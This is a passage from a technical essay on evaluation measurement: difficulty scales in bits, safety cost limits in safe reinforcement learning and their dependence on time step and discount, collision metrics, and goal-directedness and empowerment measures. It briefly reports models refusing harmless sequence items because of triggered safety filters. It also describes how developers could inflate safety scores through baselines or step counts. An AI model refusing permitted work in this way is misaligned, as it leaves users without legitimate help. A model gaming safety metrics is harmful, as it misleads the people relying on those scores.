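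Another language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invented the sequences and looked for rival rules. If a rival rule of similar complexity fitted the visible terms but continued differently, the test showed more terms or rejected the item. The reference machine then had to produce the right continuation, with or without a hint. Of 151 items, 51 passed every stage with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, 32 passed, and with Phi-4, a model from a different developer, 38 passed.

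Twelve other models each tried the items three times and had to give the next five terms of each sequence correctly. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79. A model's ability is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results passes 50 percent. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, success fell to two thirds at 129 bits and one third at 190 bits. The hardest item was 380 bits, so the scale has room for stronger models, although only ten certified items are above 190 bits. Refusals counted as failures, and some models refused hard items more often, apparently because the sequences triggered their safety filters. Excluding those models' non-answers did not change the correlation.

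The choice of reference machine is arbitrary, much like the choice of tester. If ability in bits is on a ratio scale, changing the machine should multiply all abilities by the same factor. If the change also adds an offset, the zero is arbitrary too. Theory doesn't settle which happens, because for the classical version of such complexity measures it guarantees only that values from two machines differ by at most a constant, which can be large.

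Hernández-Orallo compared the abilities of the twelve models under the three reference machines and found correlations of at least 0.985. Straight lines fitted to each pair of machines had offsets of +7, +1 and −3 bits, all statistically compatible with zero, and forcing the lines through zero barely worsened the fit. Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine takes more bits to describe the same items. Two of the twelve models had abilities close to zero under every machine, which helps keep the lines near the origin. Without those two, the correlations were 0.94 to 0.98, and the offsets were still compatible with zero but much less certain.

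This is better evidence for a ratio scale than any Atari score, but it applies to abilities, not single items. One sequence has a difficulty of 66 bits under Qwen3-14B and 8 under Phi-4, while another has 12 and 103. If the machines differed only in their units, both sequences' difficulties would change by the same factor. The differences seem to average out over a whole set of items, but a comparison based on a few could still depend on the machine. Each machine's own difficulties also predicted its successes better than the other machine's difficulties did, clearly for Qwen3-14B and slightly for Phi-4. Hernández-Orallo therefore advises against scoring a reference machine on a test it was used to build.

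### Zero and one for a safety score

Measuring a game score against random and human play removes the game's arbitrary unit and zero. It does not make units equivalent across games, and every result depends on the people and rules used to set the two reference points. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that reading a score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what capability is. For a safety score, that theory must define what counts as unsafe and what counts as safe enough.

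Random behaviour is a poor zero point for a safety score. A program that types random characters into a bank's payment system will almost never complete a transfer, so it would rank among the safest agents. An evaluator might instead set zero at the performance of the same AI model without its safeguards and one at that of a careful human clerk. Suppose that in 1,000 runs of equal length the model without safeguards makes 40 unauthorised payments, the clerk 2 and the model with safeguards 4. The score is (40 − 4) ÷ (40 − 2), or about 95 percent, although the model with safeguards makes twice as many unauthorised payments as the clerk. If the model without safeguards had made 400, the score would be about 99.5 percent for the same 4 payments. A developer could therefore raise the score by starting from a worse model.

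A count of harmful events already has a natural zero, so the only other reference point it needs is the rate people will tolerate. *Hadamard Representation* (2024) similarly scores performance in simulated humanoid tasks so that 1 is the success threshold set by the benchmark's designers. If the bank tolerates one unauthorised payment in 1,000 runs, the model is at four times the limit, regardless of its rate without safeguards. The clerk, at twice the limit, would also fail, but a scale that sets human performance at 100 percent would not show this. The limit is still a choice, and the people who would bear the harm, or a regulator acting for them, have a better claim to make it than the developer. Each kind of harm needs its own limit, and the evaluator should report the highest ratio of rate to limit, since an average could hide a serious breach.

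## Safety budgets when the time step or episode length changes

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning divide harm by a tolerated limit. They usually set this limit per episode and define an episode as a fixed number of steps, so changing the length of a step or the number of steps changes how much harm the limit allows per unit of time.

### Cost limits in Safety Gym and its successors

In this setup, the agent receives a reward and a cost at each step. It must earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost per episode at or below a limit, d. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei prefer such a limit to a penalty subtracted from the reward, because a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing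 if it is too large.

Their test suite, Safety Gym, has 18 simulated tasks with a limit on cost. A robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. By default, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the limit. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set the limit, d, to 25 and ran episodes of 1,000 steps, so a robot could be unsafe in 2.5 percent of its steps on average.

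This limit was demanding. Averaged over the 18 tasks, an algorithm that adjusted the penalty on cost during training had 2.6 percent as much cost above the limit as an unconstrained algorithm, but earned only 24 percent as much reward. Constrained Policy Optimization earned 78 percent of the unconstrained algorithm's reward, but had 59 percent of its excess cost.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, extended Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. Many researchers have kept Safety Gym's cost limit of 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for all its Safety-Gymnasium tasks. *SCPO* (2023) uses it for two tasks whose episodes last at most 250 steps, which allows four times as much cost per step as in Safety Gym. Its limit for a third task of the same length is 0.2. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe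 Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, set the limit at 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and at 5 for two other suites.

To compare results under different limits, researchers divide the cost by the limit, which also cancels the unit of cost. Keswani and colleagues count an agent as safe if this normalised cost is at most 1. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a small positive number ε to both the cost and the limit, so that the ratio is defined even when the limit is zero. In that case, the size of the ratio depends on the arbitrary choice of ε. An agent with a cost of 5 scores 6 if ε is 1, and 51 if ε is 0.1.

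Averaging across limits can also hide a violation. *FAWAC* (2024) reports the average normalised cost over limits of 10, 20 and 40. If an agent's cost were 15 under each limit, its ratios would be 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average of 0.875 looks safe, although the agent exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. Random variation can also make it unclear whether an agent meets a limit. In one task in *Stochastic Decision Horizons*, an algorithm with an average cost of 23.3 counts as meeting the limit of 25, but the confidence interval extends up to 11.4 from the average.

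Ray and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. On this view, the only thing that matters is whether the ratio exceeds 1. That reasoning suits a speed limit better than a count of injuries, because halving the number of injuries is clearly an improvement.

### The same limit in real time

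If the number of steps per episode and the safety limit stay fixed, halving the time step doubles the harm permitted per second. A 1,000-step episode lasts 100 seconds with 0.1-second steps, but only 50 seconds with 0.05-second steps. If each collision counts as 1 point, a limit of 25 points per episode allows an average of one collision every 4 seconds in the first case and one every 2 seconds in the second.

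If the robot instead receives 1 penalty point for every step it spends in a dangerous area, halving the time step doubles the total penalty for a stay of the same duration. The table compares the two kinds of penalty under a limit of 25.

| | 1,000 steps of 0.1 s | 1,000 steps of 0.05 s | 2,000 steps of 0.05 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of the episode | 100 s | 50 s | 100 s |
| Collisions allowed per second, if each costs 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
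| Time allowed in a dangerous area | 2.5 s | 1.25 s | 1.25 s |
| Share of the episode allowed there | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |

If an engineer halves the time step and doubles the number of steps per episode, an unchanged limit on unsafe steps permits the same collision rate but half as much time in a dangerous area. No single limit can preserve both. Safety Gym's default cost combines collisions with time in dangerous areas, since it records entering a dangerous area, touching a vase and pressing a wrong button all as unsafe steps. A designer can avoid the problem by measuring time in dangerous areas in seconds, counting each collision once however many steps the contact lasts, and setting a separate limit for each.

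Time steps in the standard tasks of the physics simulator MuJoCo range from 0.008 seconds, for a hopping robot, to 0.05 seconds, for a double pendulum (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021, *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*). If both tasks had a limit of 25 collisions per 1,000 steps, the hopping robot could collide about 3.1 times per second and the pendulum 0.5 times.

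### Converting the discount factor

The discount factor γ applies once per step, so it also has to change with the step. Its meaning in real time is easier to see from the time constant τ (tau), the time after which the weight of a reward has fallen to about 37 percent. If Δt is the length of a step,

γ = e^(−Δt/τ), or τ = −Δt ÷ ln γ.

For a step of 0.1 seconds and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the time constant is 0.1 ÷ 0.01005, or about 9.95 seconds. If the engineer shortens the step to 0.05 seconds, keeping the same time constant requires raising γ to e^(−0.05/9.95), or about 0.995. Leaving γ at 0.99 cuts the time constant to 4.97 seconds, which reduces the weight of a crash 30 seconds in the future from 4.9 percent to 0.2 percent.

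*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) derives exponential discounting from the requirement that an extra delay reduce the weight of a reward by the same factor however much time has already passed. If D(t) is the weight after time t, then D(t + s) = D(t) × D(s), and the only continuous solutions are exponential. The reward needs converting as well. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) divides the reward per step by Δt to get a reward per second. It also divides −ln γ by Δt to get the discount rate per second, 1/τ.

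The discount factor γ also affects what a cost limit means. Ray and colleagues add up costs without discounting, but Ji and colleagues constrain a discounted sum. A steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps without discounting, but only to 0.025 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2.5 with γ = 0.99. Applying the limit of 25 to the discounted sum would therefore permit ten times as much cost per step. In a long episode, a limit of K per step corresponds to a discounted budget of about K ÷ (1 − γ).

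A steady rate of collisions per second adds up to a discounted total of roughly that rate times the time constant τ. With τ at 9.95 seconds, a discounted budget of 2.5 allows about 0.25 collisions per second at either step length. If the step shrinks to 0.05 seconds but γ stays at 0.99, the same budget allows 0.5 per second.

Some designers discount rewards and costs differently. *SCPO* uses a discount factor of 0.99 for rewards and 0.995 for safety, so the time constant for safety is about twice as long. This ratio stays the same when the step length changes, provided the designer converts both factors to the new step length.

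### Learning with shorter time steps

Even with these conversions, the time step can affect what an agent learns. In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) studied Q-learning, which estimates the return an agent can expect from taking each action now and acting well afterwards. Suppose that steering the wrong way loses 1 point per second. One wrong action then loses about 0.1 points before the agent can correct it if the step is 0.1 seconds, but only 0.001 points if the step is 0.001 seconds. If a neural network's estimates are off by 0.01 points, the agent can still identify the better action in the first case but not in the second. Tallec and colleagues prove that in continuous time the difference in expected return between actions disappears.

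The proposed remedy, Deep Advantage Updating, estimates the state's value separately from each action's advantage per second, and scales the learning rates in proportion to the time step. It explores with random disturbances that last several steps, because independent disturbances at each step would average out when the steps are very short.

They compared this method with DDPG, a form of Q-learning for continuous actions, on five simulated tasks, and measured training in seconds of simulated time. Even with a converted discount factor, DDPG did worse with shorter steps on a four-legged robot and on the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, and its results became more erratic on a pendulum. The new method performed reasonably at every step length on the pendulum, the four-legged robot and a two-legged walker, but its results still depended on step length on HalfCheetah. The cart-pole comparison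 was inconclusive because of noise.

Park and colleagues found a different problem in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly by estimating which changes would raise the return. In an environment that involves chance, they prove that the variance of this estimate is at least

T × v ÷ (Δt × σ²),

where T is the duration of the episode, v is a lower limit on how much the return varies by chance, and σ² is the smallest variance of the policy's own random choices. Halving the step doubles this minimum.

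Their solution, Safe Action Repetition, repeats an action until the state has moved a certain distance from where the action began. The policy chooses this distance together with the action. Despite its name, the method does not enforce a cost limit. On eight MuJoCo tasks with time steps from 0.0005 to 0.05 seconds, the ordinary algorithms did worse at short steps, while the versions with action repetition mostly kept their performance and often did best at the shortest step. Another method, which fixes the duration of each action in advance, cannot react if something pushes the robot during the action, and it did worse in most of the tests with random disturbances.

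De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, found an inconsistency in the usual definition of the return. A reward normally arrives at the end of a step, but the standard formula gives the first reward full weight, as if it had arrived at the start. The formula therefore approximates a continuous total using the discount from the start of each step and the reward from the end. De Asis and Sutton correct this by starting the discount one step earlier. When all steps have the same length, this multiplies every return by the same number, so the order of policies stays the same.

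When time steps vary in length, the correction can change which policy is best. De Asis and Sutton simulated a motor that had to reach a target, with average steps of 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds and an occasional delay of about a second. Over 100 runs, with well-chosen learning rates for both versions, the corrected return never did worse than the usual one and sometimes did significantly better. The improvement grew with step length.

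With a cost limit, the correction matters even when all steps are the same length, because the limit is a fixed number. De Asis and Sutton did not study this case, but it follows from their formula. They used a discount factor of 0.25 per second, which is about 0.85 per 120-millisecond step. At that rate, an agent whose discounted cost is 0.9 under the corrected definition has a cost of about 1.06 under the usual one, so it meets a limit of 1 only under the corrected definition.

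According to *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026), ordinary Q-learning still loses the signal that ranks actions as the time step shrinks, even when rewards and discounts are converted correctly. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) argues that a guarantee about learning should separate how long a system runs from how often it makes decisions, and looks for conditions under which such guarantees hold at any decision frequency, however high.

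*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that changing the time step during testing hardly affected trained policies. Longer steps gave slightly higher scores, but only because the final reward was defined as proportional to the step. An evaluator who overlooked this convention could have mistaken the higher scores for better control.

However, the time step is sometimes more than a convention, because it can affect how well a controller works. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) lengthened the time between decisions from 32 to 128 milliseconds, since slow sensors or communication can make faster control impossible. One controller largely kept its performance, but the others became substantially worse, even though the researchers had trained them all at the slower rate. A robot moving at 2 metres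 per second travels about 6 centimetres in 32 milliseconds and 26 centimetres in 128 milliseconds, which may affect whether it can stop in time if a child steps in front of it.

### Seven quantities and four groups

Buckingham's theorem shows which combinations of these quantities do not depend on the units of reward, cost and time. The derivation below applies the theorem to a safety budget and does not come from a published source. It uses seven quantities.

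| Quantity | Symbol | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward rate | r | reward ÷ time |
| Average cost rate | c | cost ÷ time |
| Time step | Δt | time |
| Time constant of the discount | τ | time |
| Mission length | L | time |
| Cost limit per mission | d | cost |
| Price of cost | λ | reward ÷ cost |

A mission is an episode measured in real time, and the price λ (lambda) is the amount of reward that one unit of cost is worth. Seven quantities in three dimensions leave four independent groups. Two are ratios of times, Δt/τ and L/τ, and the third is the normalised cost, cL/d. Only r and λ contain the dimension of reward, so they must appear in the fourth group as the ratio λ/r, which has the dimension time divided by cost. Multiplying this ratio by c makes it dimensionless. The resulting group, λc/r, is the agent's cost, valued at the price λ, as a fraction of its reward.

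These groups are enough to rewrite the score that many algorithms maximise. Without discounting, the score is the reward minus the price of any cost above the limit, rL − λ(cL − d). Dividing it by the reward gives

1 − (λc/r) × (1 − d/(cL)),

which contains only the third and fourth groups. With discounting, the other two also matter.

Two delivery robots each incur 1 point of cost per collision. Robot A acts every 0.1 seconds, so its 1,000-step episodes last 100 seconds. It earns 50 points of reward and has 20 collisions per episode, with a limit of 25. Robot B acts every 0.05 seconds, so its 1,000-step episodes last only 50 seconds. It earns 25 points and has 14 collisions per episode, with a limit of 20. Both have a discount factor of 0.99, and each collision offsets half a point of reward. The last column of the table shows B's results under A's standards, with a 100-second mission, a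 limit of 25 and a time constant of 9.95 seconds, assuming that B's reward and collision rates stay the same.

| Group | A | B | B by A's standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δt/τ | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| L/τ | 10.05 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| cL/d | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| λc/r | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Score ÷ reward | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.97 |

Both robots earn 0.5 points per second, but B has 0.28 collisions per second and A has 0.20. When each robot is judged by its own limit, B still seems safer than A and has the better score. By A's standards, B breaks the limit and has the worse score. If we judged both robots by B's limit of 20 collisions in 50 seconds, both would pass, with ratios of 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, even though B has 40 percent more collisions per second.

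Matching all four groups does not guarantee equal safety either. Suppose robot C does everything twice as fast as A. It acts every 0.05 seconds, earns 1 point per second and has 0.4 collisions per second in missions of 50 seconds. With A's discount factor, limit and penalty, C has the same values as A in all four groups, but it hits people or objects twice as many times per second.

Bystanders do not scale with the machine, as in the large cart-pole example, so an evaluator has to add an eighth quantity, such as the number of collisions per second the evaluator will tolerate. The theorem then gives a fifth group, the actual collision rate divided by the tolerated rate, which is twice as high for C as for A. Bystanders' reaction time may also matter if they can get out of the way.

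### Collisions per time step

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys safety measures for robots controlled by models that combine vision, language and action. One common measure, the collision rate, divides the number of collisions in each episode by its number of time steps, then averages the results over all episodes.

If a robot has 2 collisions in 100 seconds, its collision rate is 0.002 per step with steps of 0.1 seconds and 0.001 per step with steps of 0.05 seconds. A developer could halve the published rate by recording the same movements twice as often. If the software instead counts every step in contact as a collision, halving the step length doubles the count for a long contact, and the rate hardly changes. A published collision rate is therefore hard to interpret without the step length and the rule for counting contacts.

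Even the meaning of a step can be unclear. Li and colleagues explain that some of these models plan a series of movements from a single observation. If a model plans ten movements at a time, its collision rate per decision is ten times its rate per movement.

Averaging the collision rates of episodes causes a further problem when a collision ends the episode. Suppose a robot crashes after 10 steps in one episode and completes nine others of 1,000 steps without a collision. The average rate is 0.01 collisions per step, because the short episode counts as much as each long one. Dividing the one collision by all 9,010 steps gives 0.00011, about 90 times less. This is the better estimate of how often the robot collides per step, at least if the risk is constant over time.

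Ray and colleagues measure the safety of training in a similar way, by dividing all costs so far by all steps so far. They prefer this cost rate to the total cost because it lets them compare training runs of different lengths, but they acknowledge that averaging over a long run can hide bad behaviour at the start. If each collision adds 1 to the total cost only once, dividing the cost rate by the step length in seconds gives collisions per second. If every unsafe step adds 1, the cost rate is the share of time spent in danger and needs no conversion.

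A robot can still score well on collisions per second by standing still, because it then rarely hits anything. Collisions per completed delivery avoid this problem and do not change with the time step, but comparing them requires deliveries of similar difficulty. Li and colleagues also object that the collision rate counts all collisions equally, whether the robot brushes against a box or injures someone.

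### Rare catastrophes hidden in an average

The normalised cost has the same weakness, because it depends only on the average. Suppose one robot is unsafe in 20 of the 1,000 steps of every episode. Another is unsafe at every step in 2 percent of its episodes and never unsafe in the rest. Both have an average cost of 20 and, with a limit of 25, a normalised cost of 0.8. In a test of 100 episodes, the second robot has a 13 percent chance of never being unsafe, which would give it a measured cost of zero.

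*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero and reports the probability that an episode has no cost. By that measure, the second robot scores 98 percent and the first scores 0 percent, although the first may only brush against something briefly in each episode. Ray and colleagues mention the option of limiting the average cost of the worst episodes instead. In the worst 5 percent of episodes, the first robot has an average cost of 20, while the second has an average of 400, which is 16 times the limit of 25. The right measure depends on whether many small harms or one large one would be worse, and the list of quantities has to reflect this judgement before anyone forms the groups.

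Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, also object that an average treats rare, severe events like frequent, mild ones. They propose counting the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. This distinguishes 20 brief contacts from one stay of 20 steps in a dangerous area, but the count depends on the time step. A 2-second stay counts as 20 steps if each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and as 40 if each lasts 0.05 seconds. Multiplying the count by the step length removes this dependence by giving the duration in seconds.

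*CSPO* (2026) measures how many training epochs an algorithm takes to return to safe behaviour after breaking the limit. An epoch has 20,000 steps in *SB-TRPO*, while Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 or 60,000 steps between updates. Recovery within three epochs can therefore involve quite different amounts of unsafe experience.

Keswani and colleagues judge individual states instead of averages. They call a state feasible if some policy can avoid every violation from there on. Their algorithm assigns −1 to a safe state and 25 to a state that violates the constraint, and learns an estimate for each state from the estimate for the next one. It treats states with estimates above zero as infeasible.

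However, the estimate also depends on the time step because it uses a discount factor. If a violation is unavoidable but still k steps away, the update rule gives a value of 26γᵏ − 1, assuming no randomness and a network that learns perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.99, this value is positive only if the violation is at most 324 steps away. That is about 32 seconds with steps of 0.1 seconds, but 16 seconds with steps of 0.05 seconds. Suppose a heavy vehicle is moving so fast that it will inevitably crash in 20 seconds. With the longer step, the algorithm classifies the state as infeasible. With the shorter step and the same discount factor, it classifies the state as safe, so the estimate does not steer the vehicle away from it. Raising the discount factor to 0.995 restores the 32-second range for the shorter step.

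## Goal pursuit and control when the list of actions changes

Lengthening the list of actions gives an agent more options at each decision, sometimes without giving it any new abilities. The delivery robot's designer listed the yard crossing twice, once for each gate. The robot could do nothing new, but a robot that picked actions at random crossed the yard more often. Agents built on language models have far longer lists, since they can delete one file with many differently worded commands. Several measures of how strongly an agent pursues a goal, or how much control it has, compare its choices with random ones or count its options, so duplicated actions can change their results.

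### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

These measures use three quantities from information theory. The entropy of a choice is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option. It is 0 bits if the agent always chooses the same option, 1 bit for an even choice between two options and 2 bits for an even choice between four.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, for the same options. It measures how much evidence a choice provides, on average, that the agent follows p rather than q. If q gives all n options equal probability, the divergence is log₂ n minus the entropy of p.

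The mutual information between an action and its outcome is the entropy of the outcome minus the entropy that remains once we know the action. It is zero if the action makes no difference. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give all three quantities in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how much attributing goals improves those predictions.

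The evaluator first chooses a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes. For each achievable average utility, the evaluator finds the most random policy that produces it. These policies range from completely random to the best possible. The evaluator then picks the one that best predicts the agent's choices. MEG is the average log-probability that this policy assigns to those choices, minus the average log-probability under uniformly random choice, summed over all decisions.

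In a Markov decision process, each policy in the series chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the value of an action, including a bonus for keeping later choices random, and β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. The algorithm adjusts β until the predicted policy earns the same average utility as the agent.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is −0.50 nats. Predicting that both moves are equally likely gives −0.69 nats. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit.

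MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. If all utilities double, the best β halves and the prediction stays the same. In an older method with a fixed β, the average log-probability for the mouse that always finds the cheese changes from −0.13 to −0.018 nats when the utilities double. Potential shaping also leaves MEG unchanged if the potential is zero at the end of the episode.

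The proof also covers negative multiples, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores the same 1 bit as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when an agent does worse than random.

MEG lies between zero and the sum of the logarithms of the number of actions available at each decision. For ten decisions with four actions each, the maximum is 20 bits. If a designer halves the time step, the same period contains 20 decisions and the maximum rises to 40 bits. MEG measures the total evidence for a goal, so a longer or more finely divided task can have a higher MEG.

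The researchers tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while wind pushed it towards a cliff. The optimal policy scored 37.8 nats. Policies that acted at random 10, 50 and 90 percent of the time scored 2.4, 0.20 and 0.008 nats. The score probably falls steeply at first because one β has to describe the whole task. A few random steps near the cliff are so harmful that the matching policy must be fairly random everywhere.

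When a neural network searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the policy with 10 percent random actions scored 26.1 nats. Easier goals lowered the score for the true reward, because more policies do well by accident. Extending the goal to two, three and four squares reduced the optimal policy's score to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 nats.

### One action under three names

Suppose an agent can "stay" or "go", and it always goes. Its divergence from uniformly random choice is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Now the designer replaces "go" with three commands that all have the same effect. The agent still goes every time, but its divergence now depends on how it chooses among the three commands. If it always uses the first, its divergence rises to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it uses all three equally often, its divergence falls to 2 − log₂ 3, or about 0.42 bits.

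Dividing by the logarithm of the number of actions does not fix the problem, because it gives 1 for the agent that always uses one command and 0.21 for the agent that uses all three. The problem comes from the comparison with random choice. A random agent now goes three times out of four instead of one time out of two, so going is weaker evidence of a goal.

Unlike the plain divergence, MEG does not depend on which command the agent uses to go. If the utility function rewards going, the most random policy that always goes gives each of the three commands for going a probability of 1/3. MEG is then log₂(1/3) − log₂(1/4), or about 0.42 bits, for both agents. However, the longer list still lowers it from 1 bit to 0.42. For an agent that always stays, the same change would raise MEG from 1 bit to 2.

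| Measure, for an agent that always goes | Stay, go | Three names, uses one | Three names, uses all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from random choice (bits) | 1 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Divergence ÷ log₂ of number of actions | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| MEG, if going has utility (bits) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Divergence between outcomes, fixed baseline (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows a method that solves the problem. The evaluator first merges all actions that have the same effect, then compares the agent with a baseline that goes half the time, however many names "go" has. Both steps are necessary. If the evaluator uses this baseline without merging the actions, and splits its probability of going equally among the three names, an agent that always uses one of them scores 2.58 bits.

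Merging is easy in a small grid but much harder when actions are sentences. The evaluator also has to decide which differences count. For example, two commands may both delete a file, but only one leaves a copy in the recycle bin.

### Goal-directedness and capability

A low MEG score can mean that an agent does not pursue the goal or that it is bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

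(actual return − random return) ÷ (return at full use of the agent's capabilities − random return).

The formula resembles the human-normalised score, with the agent's own potential in place of a human player. The scale and zero of the reward cancel, but duplicating an action can still change the score. Suppose going earns 1 point, staying earns 0, and an agent that could always go does so 80 percent of the time. Random choice earns 0.5 points on average, so the agent's score is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the list has three names for "go" and one for "stay", random choice earns 0.75 points on average and the score falls to 0.2.

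The experiments largely avoid this problem. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10 percent. Everitt and colleagues first measured how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated the tower it would build with errors of that size. For the random return, they simulated a tower of two randomly chosen blocks rather than a model typing random commands, so renaming the commands would not change that baseline.

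They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with three to five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The results depend on identifying the right subtasks, since an overlooked difficulty would look like a lack of effort.

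*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's choices in grid worlds with those of an optimal policy. One of its measures is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that never exceeds 1 bit. This measure needs careful interpretation when several actions are equally good. If the optimal policy chooses with equal probability between two equally good first moves, an agent that always takes the same one is 0.31 bits away from optimal, although it reaches the goal just as fast.

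Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. In one of their examples, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so we cannot tell whether it wanted to. MEG scores this mouse zero, which seems reasonable for a measure of evidence. Their objection that goals can be described in more or less detail is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain number of minutes, and the same match can fit both descriptions.

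Duplicated actions have the same effect. An agent that always uses the first of the three commands scores 0.42 bits for the goal "go" and 2 bits for the goal "go by the first command". MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure depends on the chosen variables. They also warn that with a flexible enough utility function, any deterministic policy looks maximally directed towards its own actions. Two laboratories can therefore compare their scores only if they describe actions and goals the same way.

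### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence its surroundings, whatever its goal. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, define it as the maximum mutual information between actions and resulting states, over all ways of choosing actions. If each action leads with certainty to a different state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of actions. A simulated taxi has higher empowerment near a waiting passenger, because picking up the passenger is another way it can affect the world.

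Taking the maximum removes the effect of duplicated actions. With "stay" and three names for "go", uniformly random choice gives a mutual information of 0.81 bits. The maximum is still 1 bit, which the agent reaches by staying half the time and dividing the other half among the three names in any way. Jung and colleagues give a more extreme example in which 99 of 100 actions have the same outcome. Random choice gives about 0.08 bits, while empowerment is 1 bit.

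Empowerment depends on how far the evaluator looks ahead. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defines it for a sequence of K actions and the state at the end. If a robot on a long track can move one place left, one place right or stay at each step, it can reach 2K + 1 places in K steps. Its empowerment is 1.6 bits for one step and 4.4 bits for ten.

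The look-ahead can change which state gives the agent more control. For a small environment, Jung and colleagues calculate the effective number of outcomes, which is 2 to the power of the empowerment in bits. One state has 1.71 effective outcomes after one step and 2.17 after two. Another has exactly 2 in both cases, so it ranks higher with a look-ahead of one step and lower with two.

Empowerment also depends on how outcomes are described. If the three ways of going leave a robot at points a thousandth of a millimetre apart, a perfect sensor distinguishes four outcomes, which gives an empowerment of 2 bits, while a coarser sensor distinguishes only two, which gives 1 bit. Jung and colleagues add a little noise to simulated machines because otherwise almost every action leads to a distinct state. Empowerment therefore depends on the look-ahead and the resolution of the outcomes instead of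 the list of actions.

### Estimates for language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) adapt the measure to agents that read and write text. They calculate the mutual information under the agent's own policy instead of the maximum, and call the result effective empowerment. The future state lies a random number of steps ahead, with shorter delays more likely, and the discount factor sets how far ahead that state tends to be.

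Effective empowerment stays the same when an action gets a second name, provided the agent's behaviour doesn't change. However, it also depends on the goals in the test. An agent that always goes has an effective empowerment of zero, because an action that is certain carries no information. If varied goals lead the agent to go half the time, it scores 1 bit, and if they lead it to go nine times out of ten, it scores 0.47 bits. Song and colleagues use varied goals to elicit varied behaviour.

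When outcomes are described in text, the same state can be counted more than once, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" mean the same thing. Song and colleagues convert descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar meanings placed close together. They then train a network to distinguish the future that followed an action from futures taken from other runs. In a grid world with reworded descriptions, their method's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a method that counted each wording as a separate state.

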